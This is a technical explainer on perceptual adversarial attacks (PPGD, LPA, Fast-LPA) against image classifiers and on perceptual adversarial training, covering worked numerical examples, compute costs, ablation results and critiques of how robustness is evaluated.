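In a two-pixel image with $J=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, gradient $\nabla\hat f=(1,\,1)$ and $\eta=0.1$, both pixels raise the loss equally fast, but changing the first increases the LPIPS distance four times as fast as changing the second. Here $J^\top J=\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$, so $(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla\hat f=(0.25,\,4)$. Scaled to an LPIPS size of $\eta$, the PPGD step is about (0.012, 0.194) and raises the loss by 0.206. A step of the same LPIPS size along the plain gradient is (0.049, 0.049) and raises the loss by only 0.097. The first pixel accounts for 94% of the squared LPIPS distance in the plain gradient step, but only 6% in the PPGD step.

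For a real photograph, the attacker can't compute this formula directly. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so $J^\top J$ has about 22.7 billion entries, and the attacker would need a new matrix at every step. Laidlaw and colleagues instead solve $J^\top J\delta=\nabla\hat f$ approximately with the conjugate gradient method. This method needs only the product of the matrix with one vector at a time.

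Each product $J^\top Jv$ takes two passes through the LPIPS network. The forward pass nudges the image slightly in the direction $v$ and measures how the activations respond:

$$Jv\approx\frac{\phi(\tilde x+hv)-\phi(\tilde x)}{h},\qquad h=0.001.$$

The attacker then holds the result fixed as a vector $w$ and uses backpropagation to find the gradient of $\phi(\tilde x)^\top w$ with respect to the image. This gradient is $J^\top w$, the product the method needs. In the two-pixel example, $v=(1,1)$ gives $w=(2,\,0.5)$ and then $J^\top w=(4,\,0.25)$.

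Starting from zero, the first iteration always produces a multiple of the plain gradient, here (0.47, 0.47). This leaves a residual of (−0.88, 0.88), which the second iteration uses to correct the direction and reach the exact answer, (0.25, 4). Two iterations are enough for two unknowns. PPGD runs five iterations for up to 150,528 unknowns, so its step is an approximation between the plain gradient and the ideal step.

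The method usually gets the sensitive directions right first and the insensitive ones last. This probably weakens PPGD somewhat, because the attacker can move furthest in the directions to which LPIPS is least sensitive. Kettunen and colleagues found enormous differences in sensitivity between directions for the original version of LPIPS. More iterations might not help much, however, because very long steps in insensitive directions would leave the region where the linear approximation holds.

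### Projecting onto an LPIPS bound

After each step, PPGD measures the image's LPIPS distance from the original and, if the distance exceeds the bound, projects the image back within it. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two projection methods.

Bisection searches the straight line between the original and the altered image for the point where the LPIPS distance reaches the bound. It tests the midpoint, continues in the half that contains that point, and repeats this ten times, which locates the point to within about a thousandth of the line's length. This shrinks every pixel's change by the same proportion, regardless of how much that change contributed to the LPIPS distance.

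Newton's method moves the image in the direction that reduces the distance $d$ fastest:

$$\tilde x\;\leftarrow\;\tilde x-\frac{d(\tilde x,x)-\epsilon+s}{\|\nabla d\|_2^2}\,\nabla d.$$

The constant $s=0.01$ makes each move slightly longer than the linear estimate requires, so that the image crosses the boundary instead of only getting closer to it. Two or three moves are usually enough.

In the two-pixel example, a change of (0.1, 0.4) has an LPIPS distance of 0.28 and raises the loss by 0.5. To meet a bound of 0.2, bisection shrinks the change to (0.071, 0.283), which raises the loss by 0.35. Newton's method without the extra constant ends near (0.032, 0.379), which raises the loss by 0.41. It does better because it mostly removes the change to the first pixel, which affects the LPIPS distance more. But Newton's method doesn't take the classifier's loss into account, so on a real network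 it can also remove changes that the attack needs.

It is partly unclear which projection method produced the published results. The appendix of the 2021 version describes both bisection and Newton's method as the one used throughout the paper. The preprint says this only of bisection, so that statement is probably left over from it. The evaluation commands published with *perceptual-advex*, the released code, select Newton's method for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet-100 commands don't name a projection, so they use the package's default.

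The printed listing of PPGD also contains a mistake. Its step line replaces the image with the scaled step, while the text adds the step to the image. Following the listing literally would discard the photograph and leave a faint, nearly black pattern, which bisection would then mix with the original to produce a dimmed copy. In the preprint, PPGD cut an ordinary ImageNet-100 network's accuracy from 86.5% to 0.3%. Dimming could hardly have done that, so the experiments almost certainly added the step, and the text is the better guide for reimplementing the attack.

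### LPA: a penalty instead of a wall

LPA follows Carlini and Wagner's approach of moving the constraint into the objective:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2-\epsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero inside the bound, so the attacker only has to raise the loss there. Outside the bound, the penalty is λ times the excess distance. If the bound is 0.5 and the image is at a distance of 0.7, the penalty is 0.002 when λ is 0.01 and 20 when λ is 100. The image can drift far outside the bound when λ is small, while a large λ pulls it back almost regardless of the loss.

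No single λ suits every image, so LPA searches for one:

1. *Start.* The attacker adds faint random noise to the original image and sets λ to 0.01.
2. *Climb.* For $T$ rounds, the attacker computes the gradient of the penalised objective, scales it to length 1 and moves the image in that direction.
3. *Raise the penalty.* If the image ends outside the bound, the attacker multiplies λ by 10 and climbs again from where the image is. LPA runs five such climbs, so λ can go as high as 100.
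4. *Project.* If the image is still outside at the end, the attacker projects it back as in PPGD.

The step size is again measured in LPIPS distance. It starts near ε and shrinks to a tenth of ε over each run of gradient ascent, following $\eta=\epsilon\cdot 0.1^{t/T}$ at step $t$ of $T$. For ε = 0.5, it is about 0.16 halfway through and 0.05 at the end. Early steps can therefore cross most of the permitted region, and late steps make smaller changes to the image near the boundary.

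To convert η into a pixel change, the attacker makes a small trial move along the gradient and measures how much LPIPS changes. If a trial move of length 0.1 changes LPIPS by 0.04, the rate is 0.4 per unit of length, so a step of 0.2 in LPIPS needs a move of length 0.5. This calculation sets only the length of the step. LPA doesn't compute PPGD's improved direction, which more than doubled the gain in the two-pixel example.

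Even so, LPA is much stronger than PPGD in the published tests, probably in part because of how it uses the LPIPS distance. PPGD chooses each step without regard to how much of the bound the image has already used, and bisection then weakens the whole change. Once LPA crosses the bound, its gradient accounts for both the loss and the distance, so it can reduce the parts of the change that add a lot of distance but raise the loss only a little. LPA also takes more rounds in total, which may contribute. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately.

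### What the attacks cost

Laidlaw and colleagues give PPGD and LPA 40 rounds in testing, against 200 for the other attacks, because each round takes more computation. The table shows the number of passes through a network for one image if PPGD projects after every round and both attacks use bisection. "Self" marks the self-bounded attacks.

| Attack | LPIPS network | Forward passes | Backward passes |
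|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD, 40 rounds | Self | 760 | 280 |
| PPGD, 40 rounds | AlexNet | 800 | 280 |
| LPA, 5 × 40 rounds | Self | 412 | 200 |
| LPA, 5 × 40 rounds | AlexNet | 612 | 400 |
| PGD, 200 rounds | None | 200 | 200 |

These totals are the sums of the passes that Laidlaw and colleagues list for each operation. They report higher totals for backward passes, apparently because they include the projection, although projection by bisection needs only forward passes.

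Projection by bisection takes 11 forward passes per round, more than half of PPGD's total. Projection by Newton's method typically takes three or four, plus two or three backward passes. LPA projects only once, at the end, so the choice of projection method hardly affects how much computation it takes.

When AlexNet supplies the distance, PPGD makes only 40 forward and 40 backward passes through the classifier. Its other passes go through AlexNet, which takes much less compute than a ResNet-50. LPA makes 200 passes through the classifier in each direction. That is too slow for training, where the attack has to run on every batch, so PAT trains with Fast-LPA, a variant without the repeated runs of gradient ascent or the final projection.

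### Eight variants against one network

In the preprint, Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one PAT-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 with every combination of attack, LPIPS network and projection. The network classified 72.8% of unaltered images correctly. The bounds were 0.5 for self-bounded attacks and 1 for attacks bounded with AlexNet. The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack, in percent.

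| Attack | LPIPS network | Bisection | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | Self | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 55.7 | 50.5 |
| LPA | Self | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| LPA | AlexNet | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The 2021 version repeats the comparison at half these bounds. Accuracy under LPA with AlexNet was 2.4% with one projection and 4.2% with the other. Under self-bounded LPA it was 53.8% and 39.6%, so the projection alone can change measured robust accuracy by 14 points. The two versions are not directly comparable because an ImageNet-100 attack in the preprint had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, while the commands released for the later version set no target, which makes an attack easier. This probably explains why self-bounded LPA lowered accuracy more at the smaller bound.

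In both versions, the largest difference is between self-bounded LPA and LPA with AlexNet. The accuracies match those of the preprint's PAT-self network, which was trained on attacks bounded by its own activations. This training partly explains the difference, because the self-bounded attacks resemble the ones used in it.

The self-bounded distance also limits how far an attack can move the classifier's logits, which a distance computed with AlexNet does not. A ResNet-50 computes its logits from its last group of layers, and LPIPS compares the activations of that same group. A change that stays small under the classifier's own LPIPS must therefore leave those activations nearly the same, apart from their overall strength at each position.

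### Why comparisons need a fixed network

Self-bounded attacks are unsuitable for ranking classifiers because each classifier's own activations define the LPIPS distance. If small changes to an image shift a network's activations a lot, those changes have a large LPIPS distance, and fewer of them fit inside the bound. The network can then score well even if it is no more reliable than another network on the same images.

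The preprint's human study gives another reason. Participants saw an original image and its altered version and tried to pick the original. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how well the participants' success rate correlated with LPIPS distance computed from various networks. The correlation was between 0.81 and 0.85 for three ordinarily trained networks, but only 0.62 for a PAT-self network and 0.61 for a PAT-AlexNet network, little better than the 0.58 for plain L2 distance. A finished PAT classifier's own distance is therefore a poor guide to what people can see.

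Using one fixed AlexNet for every classifier avoids both problems, but only within one dataset. The released commands load a separate AlexNet for CIFAR-10, so a bound of 0.5 applies to distances computed with different networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100.

### How a weak attack overstates robustness

In *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond $\ell_p$ Metrics*, Liang et al. (2022) measured how often PPGD and LPA miss a harmful image that lies within the bound. They attacked a released PAT-AlexNet network on ImageNet-100 at an AlexNet bound of 0.5, using the attacks from the PAT paper and the general-purpose solver PyGRANSO.

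PyGRANSO handles the loss and the bound together. It uses earlier gradients to estimate curvature and tests step lengths before choosing one. It stops when the image satisfies the bound and no small change is expected to improve the result, whereas PPGD and LPA stop after a fixed number of rounds. Liang and colleagues capped the margin loss at 0.01, because any positive value already means the network has made a mistake, and a larger loss could keep the solver from returning to the bound. They also ran every attack with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The table shows the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded within the bound and the percentage on which it ended outside the bound.

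| Attack | Margin loss: success | Margin loss: outside | Cross-entropy: success | Cross-entropy: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 38.5 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 5.4 |
| LPA | 97.0 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.0 |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8 | 41.6 | 3.5 | 73.8 |
| PyGRANSO | 100 | 0.0 | 93.6 | 0.6 |

PPGD alone overstates the network's robustness to LPIPS-bounded changes. The network withstands PPGD on 61.5% of images, but an image that fools the network existed within the bound every time. PAT-AlexNet trains on changes bounded by AlexNet's LPIPS distance, so it has no measurable robustness at this bound even to the kind of change it was trained for. The paper doesn't test whether people would notice the solver's changes.

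LPA's results came close to the solver's, so a low accuracy under LPA is believable, and an accuracy near zero could fall only slightly further under a better attack. Accuracy under PPGD is a loose upper limit on worst-case accuracy. It can still help compare networks when LPA brings all of them close to zero, but only if PPGD is about equally far from the true worst case on each.

An attack can be weak because it runs for too few rounds. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, ran two of AutoAttack's component attacks for up to 500 rounds on CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 on ImageNet-100 images. The round that produced the best result varied widely from image to image and often came after AutoAttack's default limit. For some images, even the longer runs may have been too short. PPGD's 40 rounds could easily also be too few. The simplest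 check is to double the number of rounds and see whether accuracy keeps falling.

LPA can also fail because of its penalty weight, λ. If λ is too small, the image ends far outside the bound, and the final projection may shrink the perturbation so much that the classifier is correct again. If λ is too large, the attack uses its steps to reduce the LPIPS distance instead of fooling the classifier. LPA tries values of λ that are ten times apart, so the best value for a given image may lie between two of them. The published algorithm also returns the last image it reaches, even if an earlier round of gradient ascent found a successful one inside the bound. An implementation can avoid this by saving every successful image.

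A third cause is masked gradients, where the network is easy to fool but its gradient is close to zero or points in an unhelpful direction. The compression defence that Shin and Song broke looked strong for a related reason, because the first attack computed its gradients without accounting for the compression. PPGD and LPA use gradients from two networks, so a poor gradient from either one can weaken the attack. A milder form of the problem may explain part of the difference between the two losses in the table. When a network is almost certain of the right class, the gradient of cross-entropy nearly vanishes, while the margin loss still responds to changes in the logits.

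For L2 and L∞, AutoAttack includes a black-box attack to guard against masked gradients. PPGD and LPA have no such attack, and PyGRANSO also uses gradients. Masking makes attacks fail, so it can't explain a 100% success rate. Masking is the biggest concern when a defence scores well under LPA, especially if the defence alters its input or activations in a way that blocks backpropagation.

Running several attacks, as AutoAttack does, gives a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy. For L∞ changes of about 4 levels, the strongest single attack in the 2022 tests left the PAT-AlexNet network with 48.0% accuracy. Counting the successes of both AutoAttack's PGD variant and PyGRANSO lowered this to 45.2%, because each attack succeeded on some images where the other failed.

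An attacker can also search for the smallest change that causes a mistake. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does this for several distances, including LPIPS with AlexNet, and Liang and colleagues recommend the same kind of search for evaluating classifiers. If the smallest such change found for an image has an LPIPS distance of 0.3, the classifier fails on that image at every bound from 0.3 upwards. One search per image therefore estimates robust accuracy at all bounds, although a better search might find a smaller change.

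## How perceptual adversarial training works

PAT keeps the two-part problem of ordinary adversarial training and replaces the Lp ball with the neural perceptual threat model. Laidlaw and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta_f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde x,\,x)\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{ce}(f(\tilde x),\, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta_f$ is the classifier's weights, $d$ is the LPIPS distance and $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is cross-entropy. PAT never trains on StAdv, ReColorAdv or the other test attacks. Any robustness to them has to come from similarities between their changes and those that the LPIPS-bounded attack happens to find.

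### One training step

On CIFAR-10, each training step uses 50 images.

1. *Select.* The classifier labels the 50 unaltered images. Suppose it gets 40 right. Only these 40 go on to the attack.
2. *Attack.* Fast-LPA, the cheaper variant of LPA, alters each of the 40 images over ten rounds, using the classifier's current weights.
3. *Update.* The 40 altered images and the 10 unaltered ones form the training batch. The optimiser computes the cross-entropy for all 50 against their true labels and adjusts the weights once. The next batch then faces an attack on the new weights.

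Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, had already used this selection rule to protect accuracy on unaltered images. They argue that a fixed bound is too large for images close to another class. In their example, the L∞ ball of 8 levels around a CIFAR-10 bird contains an image that looks like a deer. A network that learns to label the whole ball "bird" will misclassify some real deer. An image the classifier already misclassifies is probably a hard case of this sort, and attacking it would make it harder.

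Balaji and colleagues' full method also gives each image its own bound, which grows when PGD fails to fool the network and shrinks when PGD succeeds. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 83.2% to 87.3%, while accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. PAT uses only the selection rule from this method and keeps the same ε for every image, so these figures don't measure the effect of the rule alone.

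The rule also makes the start of training easier. An untrained network with ten classes gets about one image in ten right by chance, so Fast-LPA alters only about five of the first 50 images. The share of altered images grows as the classifier improves.

The training objective uses cross-entropy throughout, but Fast-LPA increases the margin loss instead, so it solves a slightly different problem. The two losses can favour different images. Using the margin loss probably makes the training images better at fooling the network. When Liang and colleagues ran Fast-LPA against a network already trained with PAT, the attack succeeded within the bound far more often with the margin loss than with cross-entropy.

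### Fast-LPA

Fast-LPA replaces the repeated searches of full LPA with a single run and raises the penalty along the way. It adds faint random noise to the original image, and in round $t$ of $T$ it computes

$$\Delta=\nabla_{\tilde x}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda_t\max\big(0,\,d(\tilde x,x)-\epsilon\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda_t=10^{t/T},\qquad \eta_t=\epsilon\cdot 0.1^{t/T}.$$

It then moves the image in the direction of Δ, far enough to change the LPIPS distance by about $\eta_t$. As in full LPA, it uses a small trial move to find the step length. With ε = 0.5 and ten rounds, the penalty weight λ and the step size η change as follows.

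| Round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight λ | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Step size η (LPIPS) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The first two steps add up to 0.71, so the image can already be outside the bound after two rounds. From then on, λ determines whether later steps move it back toward the bound. Moving further out increases the attack's objective as long as each extra unit of LPIPS distance raises the margin loss by more than λ.

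Suppose the loss rises by 4.5 per unit of distance. The image keeps moving outwards through round 6, when λ is 4.0, and turns back in round 7, when λ reaches 5.0. But the last four steps add up to only 0.29, so an image at a distance of 0.9 when it turns back can return only to about 0.61, which is still outside the bound. If the loss rises by more than 10 per unit, the image never turns back.

Fast-LPA saves time by omitting full LPA's final projection, so an image that ends up outside the perceptual bound stays there, as many did in Liang and colleagues' test. Fast-LPA is therefore unsuitable for measuring robust accuracy, because a classifier shouldn't be penalized for misclassifying an image outside the bound. In training, such an image is only a harder example than the bound requires. Omitting the projection has a large effect on the finished classifier.

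### PAT-self and PAT-AlexNet

PAT-self computes the LPIPS distance from the activations of the classifier it is training, so it does not need a second network.

The drawback is that the distance changes with every update, so a given ε has no fixed meaning. As the classifier learns to keep its activations steady under attack, the same visible change probably produces a smaller distance, so a constant ε would allow larger visible changes late in training. The distance may also come to match human perception less closely, as the preprint's human study found for a trained PAT-self network.

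A distance that changes during training also weakens the theoretical support for adversarial training. Danskin's theorem, which justifies updating the weights at the worst-case image, assumes that the set of permitted changes doesn't depend on the weights, but in PAT-self it does. The update treats the altered images as fixed and ignores that new weights would permit different ones. One benefit is that training doesn't directly reward inflating the distances to exclude harmful images.

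PAT-AlexNet measures distances with a separate AlexNet whose weights stay fixed, so the permitted set around each image doesn't change during training. AlexNet's distances also correlated best with people's answers. The attack is harder to withstand because the bound doesn't limit how far the classifier's own activations move.

PAT-AlexNet needs a suitable AlexNet before training begins, so for CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues first trained one on that dataset. Any blind spots in this network last throughout training, so the classifier may keep learning from visible changes that AlexNet scores as small. PAT-AlexNet also trains with the same AlexNet distance that bounds the PPGD and LPA attacks in the tests.

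### Settings and training time

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with about 23.5 million weights using stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after every batch. The table gives their 2021 settings. The ImageNet-100 bounds come from the training commands in *perceptual-advex*.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound, PAT-self | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bound, PAT-AlexNet | 1.0 | 0.25 |
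| Fast-LPA rounds | 10 | 10 |
| Images per step | 50 | 128 |
| Epochs | 100 | 90 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tenfold cuts to the learning rate | Epochs 75 and 90 | Epochs 30, 60 and 80 |
| Training time, PAT-self | About 12 hours, one GPU | About 5 days, four GPUs |

Training on CIFAR-10 takes about 12 hours on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The run consists of 100,000 steps of about 0.43 seconds each, using CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The ImageNet-100 run takes about 480 GPU-hours, 40 times as many.

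PAT takes only somewhat longer than ordinary adversarial training. Ten rounds of PGD require ten forward and ten backward passes through the classifier. Ten rounds of self-bounded Fast-LPA require 21 forward passes and about ten backward passes, because each round includes a trial move. If AlexNet is used to measure distance, the classifier makes only ten passes in each direction, and the extra passes go through AlexNet, which requires much less computation. The selection rule adds one forward pass per batch but skips the attack on images the classifier already gets wrong.

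Training times vary between implementations. In *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021) needed 1,683 minutes (about 28 hours) to train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with Fast-LPA, probably with different hardware and settings. They cut this to 767 minutes by training mostly on a selected 40% of the data. After a warm-up on all images, their method periodically attacks the whole training set and records how each batch would change the last layer's weights. It then selects some of the batches and weights them so that their combined effect is close to that of the full set.

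The shortcut lowered accuracy slightly, from 86.0% to 83.2% on unaltered images and from 48.0% to 46.6% on average over attacks not used in training. Dolatabadi and colleagues also halved the training time on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, from about 94 hours to 47.

### What changes when parts of PAT are removed

To find out which parts of PAT matter, Laidlaw and colleagues changed one or two at a time and trained the variants on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Clean" is accuracy on unaltered images. Union accuracy covers the L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks, and the unseen mean is the average accuracy over the same four.

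| Variant | Bound | Clean | Union | L∞ | StAdv | Unseen mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT-self | 0.5 | 82.4 | 21.9 | 30.2 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| No decay of the step size | 0.5 | 82.7 | 17.2 | 37.5 | 39.7 | 48.1 |
| No increase of λ | 0.5 | 85.1 | 8.1 | 33.7 | 27.8 | 42.1 |
| Neither decay nor increase | 0.5 | 82.1 | 19.6 | 36.7 | 44.8 | 49.2 |
| Attack on all images | 0.5 | 74.5 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 56.6 | 46.6 |
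| Projection added | 0.5 | 83.9 | 5.8 | 35.7 | 17.9 | 41.4 |
| Smaller bound | 0.4 | 84.1 | 4.9 | 31.1 | 10.3 | 36.3 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 0.7 | 80.0 | 16.7 | 35.5 | 33.2 | 45.3 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 1.0 | 71.6 | 27.8 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 48.5 |

The nine networks rank in the same order by union accuracy as by StAdv accuracy. StAdv accuracy ranges from 10.3% to 64.5%, while L∞ accuracy ranges only from 28.7% to 37.5% and is lowest for the network with the best union accuracy. The networks therefore differ in union accuracy mostly because some are better than others at classifying images with displaced pixels.

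PAT had the highest union accuracy when trained with both a shrinking step and a rising λ, and Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that this combination works best. But the network trained with neither had the highest unseen mean in the table, 49.2%, at almost the same clean accuracy as standard PAT-self. It also had higher union accuracy than the networks that lacked only one of the two. The table doesn't show how much results vary from run to run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

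The fall from 21.9% to 8.1% without the increase in λ is too large to dismiss in this way. The paper doesn't give the constant value of λ used instead. A high value would fit the result, since it would keep the training images closer to the originals, and clean accuracy did rise by 2.7 points.

Attacking all images, including those the classifier gets wrong, raised union accuracy by 4.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Attacking only correctly classified images therefore trades some robustness for accuracy on ordinary images, and a user who values robustness more could reasonably drop this restriction.

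### The effective training bound

Adding a projection step, which makes the attack obey its own bound, cut union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute much of PAT's robustness to the images that the attack leaves outside the bound without this step, which make the effective training bound larger than ε.

They tested the idea by leaving out the projection again and lowering ε to 0.4. Union accuracy was 4.9% and clean accuracy 84.1%, close to the 5.8% and 83.9% with projection at 0.5. The two networks differed more on StAdv, with accuracies of 10.3% and 17.9%. Lowering ε by a fifth removed more than three-quarters of PAT-self's union accuracy, so small differences in how an implementation enforces the bound can have a large effect on robustness.

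The training bound also helps explain why PAT-AlexNet did better than PAT-self on CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and colleagues generated images with all four test attacks and measured their average LPIPS distance from the originals. The average was 0.88 using a PAT-trained ResNet-50 and 1.13 using AlexNet. PAT-self had a training bound of 0.5, so the average test attack was 76% beyond it. PAT-AlexNet had a bound of 1.0, which the average test attack exceeded by only 13%, so it had to generalise much less far.

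When they reduced the AlexNet bound to 0.7 to make the comparison fairer, union accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.7% and clean accuracy rose from 71.6% to 80.0%. They say the average test attack is about 80% beyond this bound, but its distance of 1.13 is only 61% more than 0.7. If 61% is right, PAT-AlexNet still had the easier task, yet it scored below PAT-self's 21.9%. The bound therefore explains most of PAT-AlexNet's advantage but probably not every difference between the two variants. The percentages beyond the bound are rough because they start from the nominal ε, which Fast-LPA may overshoot by different amounts with different networks.

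*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* extends the comparison to an AlexNet bound of 0.5. At that bound, PAT-AlexNet had 86.6% clean accuracy and 2.1% union accuracy. Its StAdv accuracy was 5.8%, compared with 64.5% at a bound of 1.0. Laidlaw and colleagues' L2-trained network had 85.0% clean accuracy and 4.0% union accuracy, so replacing the L2 ball with a small LPIPS bound did not improve union accuracy.

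On ImageNet-100 the order of the two variants reverses. PAT-self had 32.5% union accuracy and 72.6% clean accuracy, and PAT-AlexNet had 25.5% and 75.7%. The released commands set ε to 0.25 for both, but AlexNet distances are about twice as large as those from a ResNet-50, so the same ε is a tighter limit for PAT-AlexNet. This would explain its higher clean accuracy and lower union accuracy. PAT-AlexNet was also trained at half the distance LPA later used to test it, which is likely one reason it withstood so few of those attacks.

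A larger training bound also helps ordinary adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on StAdv at the standard bound had 53.9% accuracy against that attack, while PAT-AlexNet, which was never trained on StAdv, had 64.5%. Doubling the StAdv training bound raised accuracy from 53.9% to 76.1%. PAT's apparent advantage over training on the attack itself therefore came partly from training on larger changes.

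Laidlaw and colleagues argue that L2 training with a larger bound wouldn't do as well as PAT, because L2 and L∞ distances differ enormously between types of attack. An Lp ball large enough to include the StAdv images would also include very large changes of other types, and training on those would badly damage accuracy. LPIPS gives the different attacks similar distances, so one moderate bound can cover them all.

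Comparing networks with similar clean accuracy gives some support to this argument. On ImageNet-100, the L2-trained network had 75.3% clean accuracy and 12.3% union accuracy, while PAT-AlexNet had 75.7% and 25.5%. The gap in union accuracy was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the L2-trained network had 85.0% clean accuracy and 4.0% union accuracy, while the PAT-self variant without the increase in λ had 85.1% and 8.1%.

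## Choosing seen and unseen attacks and setting their strength

A robustness score for PAT depends on which attacks the tester counts as unseen and how large a change the tester lets each attack make. Researchers have made these choices in different ways, and a classifier can look strong under some choices and weak under others.

### Two meanings of "unseen"

Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack unseen if the classifier didn't train on it. StAdv is unseen for a network trained on L∞ changes but seen for one trained on StAdv. PAT trains only on Fast-LPA, so L∞, L2, StAdv, ReColorAdv and JPEG are unseen for it. Kang and colleagues set a stricter condition for an unforeseen attack. The defence's designer must not know about it, and it must leave the image's true label unchanged.

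The unseen mean follows the PAT definition, so it should cover a different set of attacks for each network, but the published figures don't quite do this. On ImageNet-100, the L2-trained network had accuracies of 46.1%, 56.6%, 22.8% and 31.2% under the four attacks it hadn't trained on. These average 39.2%, but Laidlaw and colleagues give 31.5%, which is close to the sum divided by five. The other networks trained on a single attack show the same pattern on both datasets, while the PAT figures are correct. PAT-self averages 48.6% on the same four attacks, so it beats L2 training by about 9 points, not the 15 that the published means suggest.

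*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* defines foreseen and unforeseen attackers by comparing two sets of images. The source threat model $S$ is the set of changed images available in training, and the target threat model $T$ is the set used against the classifier at test time. The attacker is foreseen if $T$ lies inside $S$, and unforeseen if $T$ contains all of $S$ plus other images.

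The two definitions can classify the same attack in opposite ways. Suppose a network trains on L∞ changes of up to 4 levels and the attacker uses changes of up to 8. This is a seen attack at a larger bound under the PAT definition, but an unforeseen attacker under the set-based one. StAdv against the same network is unseen under the PAT definition. It is neither foreseen nor unforeseen under the set-based one, because the set of images allowed in training and the set StAdv can produce each contain images that the other lacks.

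The set-based definition makes it possible to say what the training loss guarantees. Let $L_N(f)$ be the average over all images of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within threat model $N$, and let $\hat L_N(f)$ be the same average over the training images. If $T$ lies inside $S$, then $L_T(f)$ can't exceed $L_S(f)$. If $T$ contains $S$, then $L_T(f)$ is at least as large as $L_S(f)$ and could be much larger. The total gap splits into two parts:

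$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\underbrace{L_T(f)-L_S(f)}_{\text{new kinds of change}}+\underbrace{L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)}_{\text{new images}}.$$

For example, a classifier might misclassify 20% of its training images under the source attack, 45% of new images under the same attack, and 70% of new images under the target attack. The gap between the first and last error rates is 50 points, and half of it comes from the new kinds of change the target attack makes to images.

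The paper also proves an upper limit on the part due to new kinds of change. The limit is proportional to how far the network's internal features can move, on average, between two images in the same target set. A defender can't calculate the limit without knowing the target. *Position* (2024), a paper on open problems in resisting adversarial examples, concludes that there is still little theory to predict which other attacks a robust network will withstand.

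### How much of the test the LPIPS bound already covers

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* objects to calling PAT's test attacks unforeseen, because the LPIPS-bounded attack is the strongest in the PAT experiments and its threat model contains a large portion of the other threat models. If so, PAT trains on a large set of changes and is then tested mostly on parts of that set.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that, on ImageNet-100, LPA succeeded on nearly all the photographs on which the L2 attack or StAdv succeeded. This seems to support the objection, but it only shows that the attacks fool the classifier on the same photographs. The altered versions could still be very different, and the StAdv version could lie outside the LPIPS bound.

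The LPIPS distances are more direct evidence, and they suggest that the training bounds don't contain all the test images. On CIFAR-10, the average distance of the test attacks was 13% above the training bound of PAT-AlexNet and 76% above that of PAT-self. Some test images must therefore lie outside each bound, and for PAT-self probably most do. But Fast-LPA sometimes leaves its own images outside the bound, so training can reach further than ε suggests. The objection is therefore fairly strong for PAT-AlexNet at a bound of 1.0 and weaker for PAT-self.

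A tester could find out how much this matters by measuring the LPIPS distance between each attacked image and its original, then reporting accuracy separately for images inside and outside the training bound. High accuracy outside the bound would be much better evidence of generalisation than a single overall accuracy figure.

The test attacks also had some influence on how PAT was set up, although the classifier never trained on them. Laidlaw and colleagues say they gave PAT-self a smaller training bound than PAT-AlexNet because the test attacks had smaller distances under a PAT-trained ResNet-50 than under AlexNet. This could matter a lot, because PAT-self's union accuracy is very sensitive to its training bound.

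### Testing on the union of source and target

An attack such as StAdv fits the set-based definition if the tester defines the target as the union of the attack's set and the source set. The attacker can then use whichever kind of change works on a given image, so the measure to report is union accuracy over the two attacks.

The separate accuracies against two attacks aren't enough to calculate how many images withstand both. If 50 of 100 images withstand the source attack and 40 withstand StAdv, anywhere from 0 to 40 could withstand both. The tester therefore has to record the outcome of each attack on each image.

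PAT looks much weaker when its source attack, LPA, is included. On CIFAR-10, PAT-AlexNet had 27.8% union accuracy over the four attacks it hadn't trained on. Under LPA it had only 9.8% accuracy, even though the AlexNet bound was 0.5, half its training bound. Its accuracy on any union that includes LPA therefore can't exceed 9.8%. The 27.8% figure is the relevant one for judging whether protection carries over to other kinds of change, but an attacker who knows about PAT can also use LPA.

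### Equal visibility and inherited bounds

Even with a fixed list of attacks, a tester can change the ranking of classifiers by making one attack stronger and another weaker. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to prevent this by using the medium bounds from their human study, which they chose so that people would notice each attack's changes about equally often.

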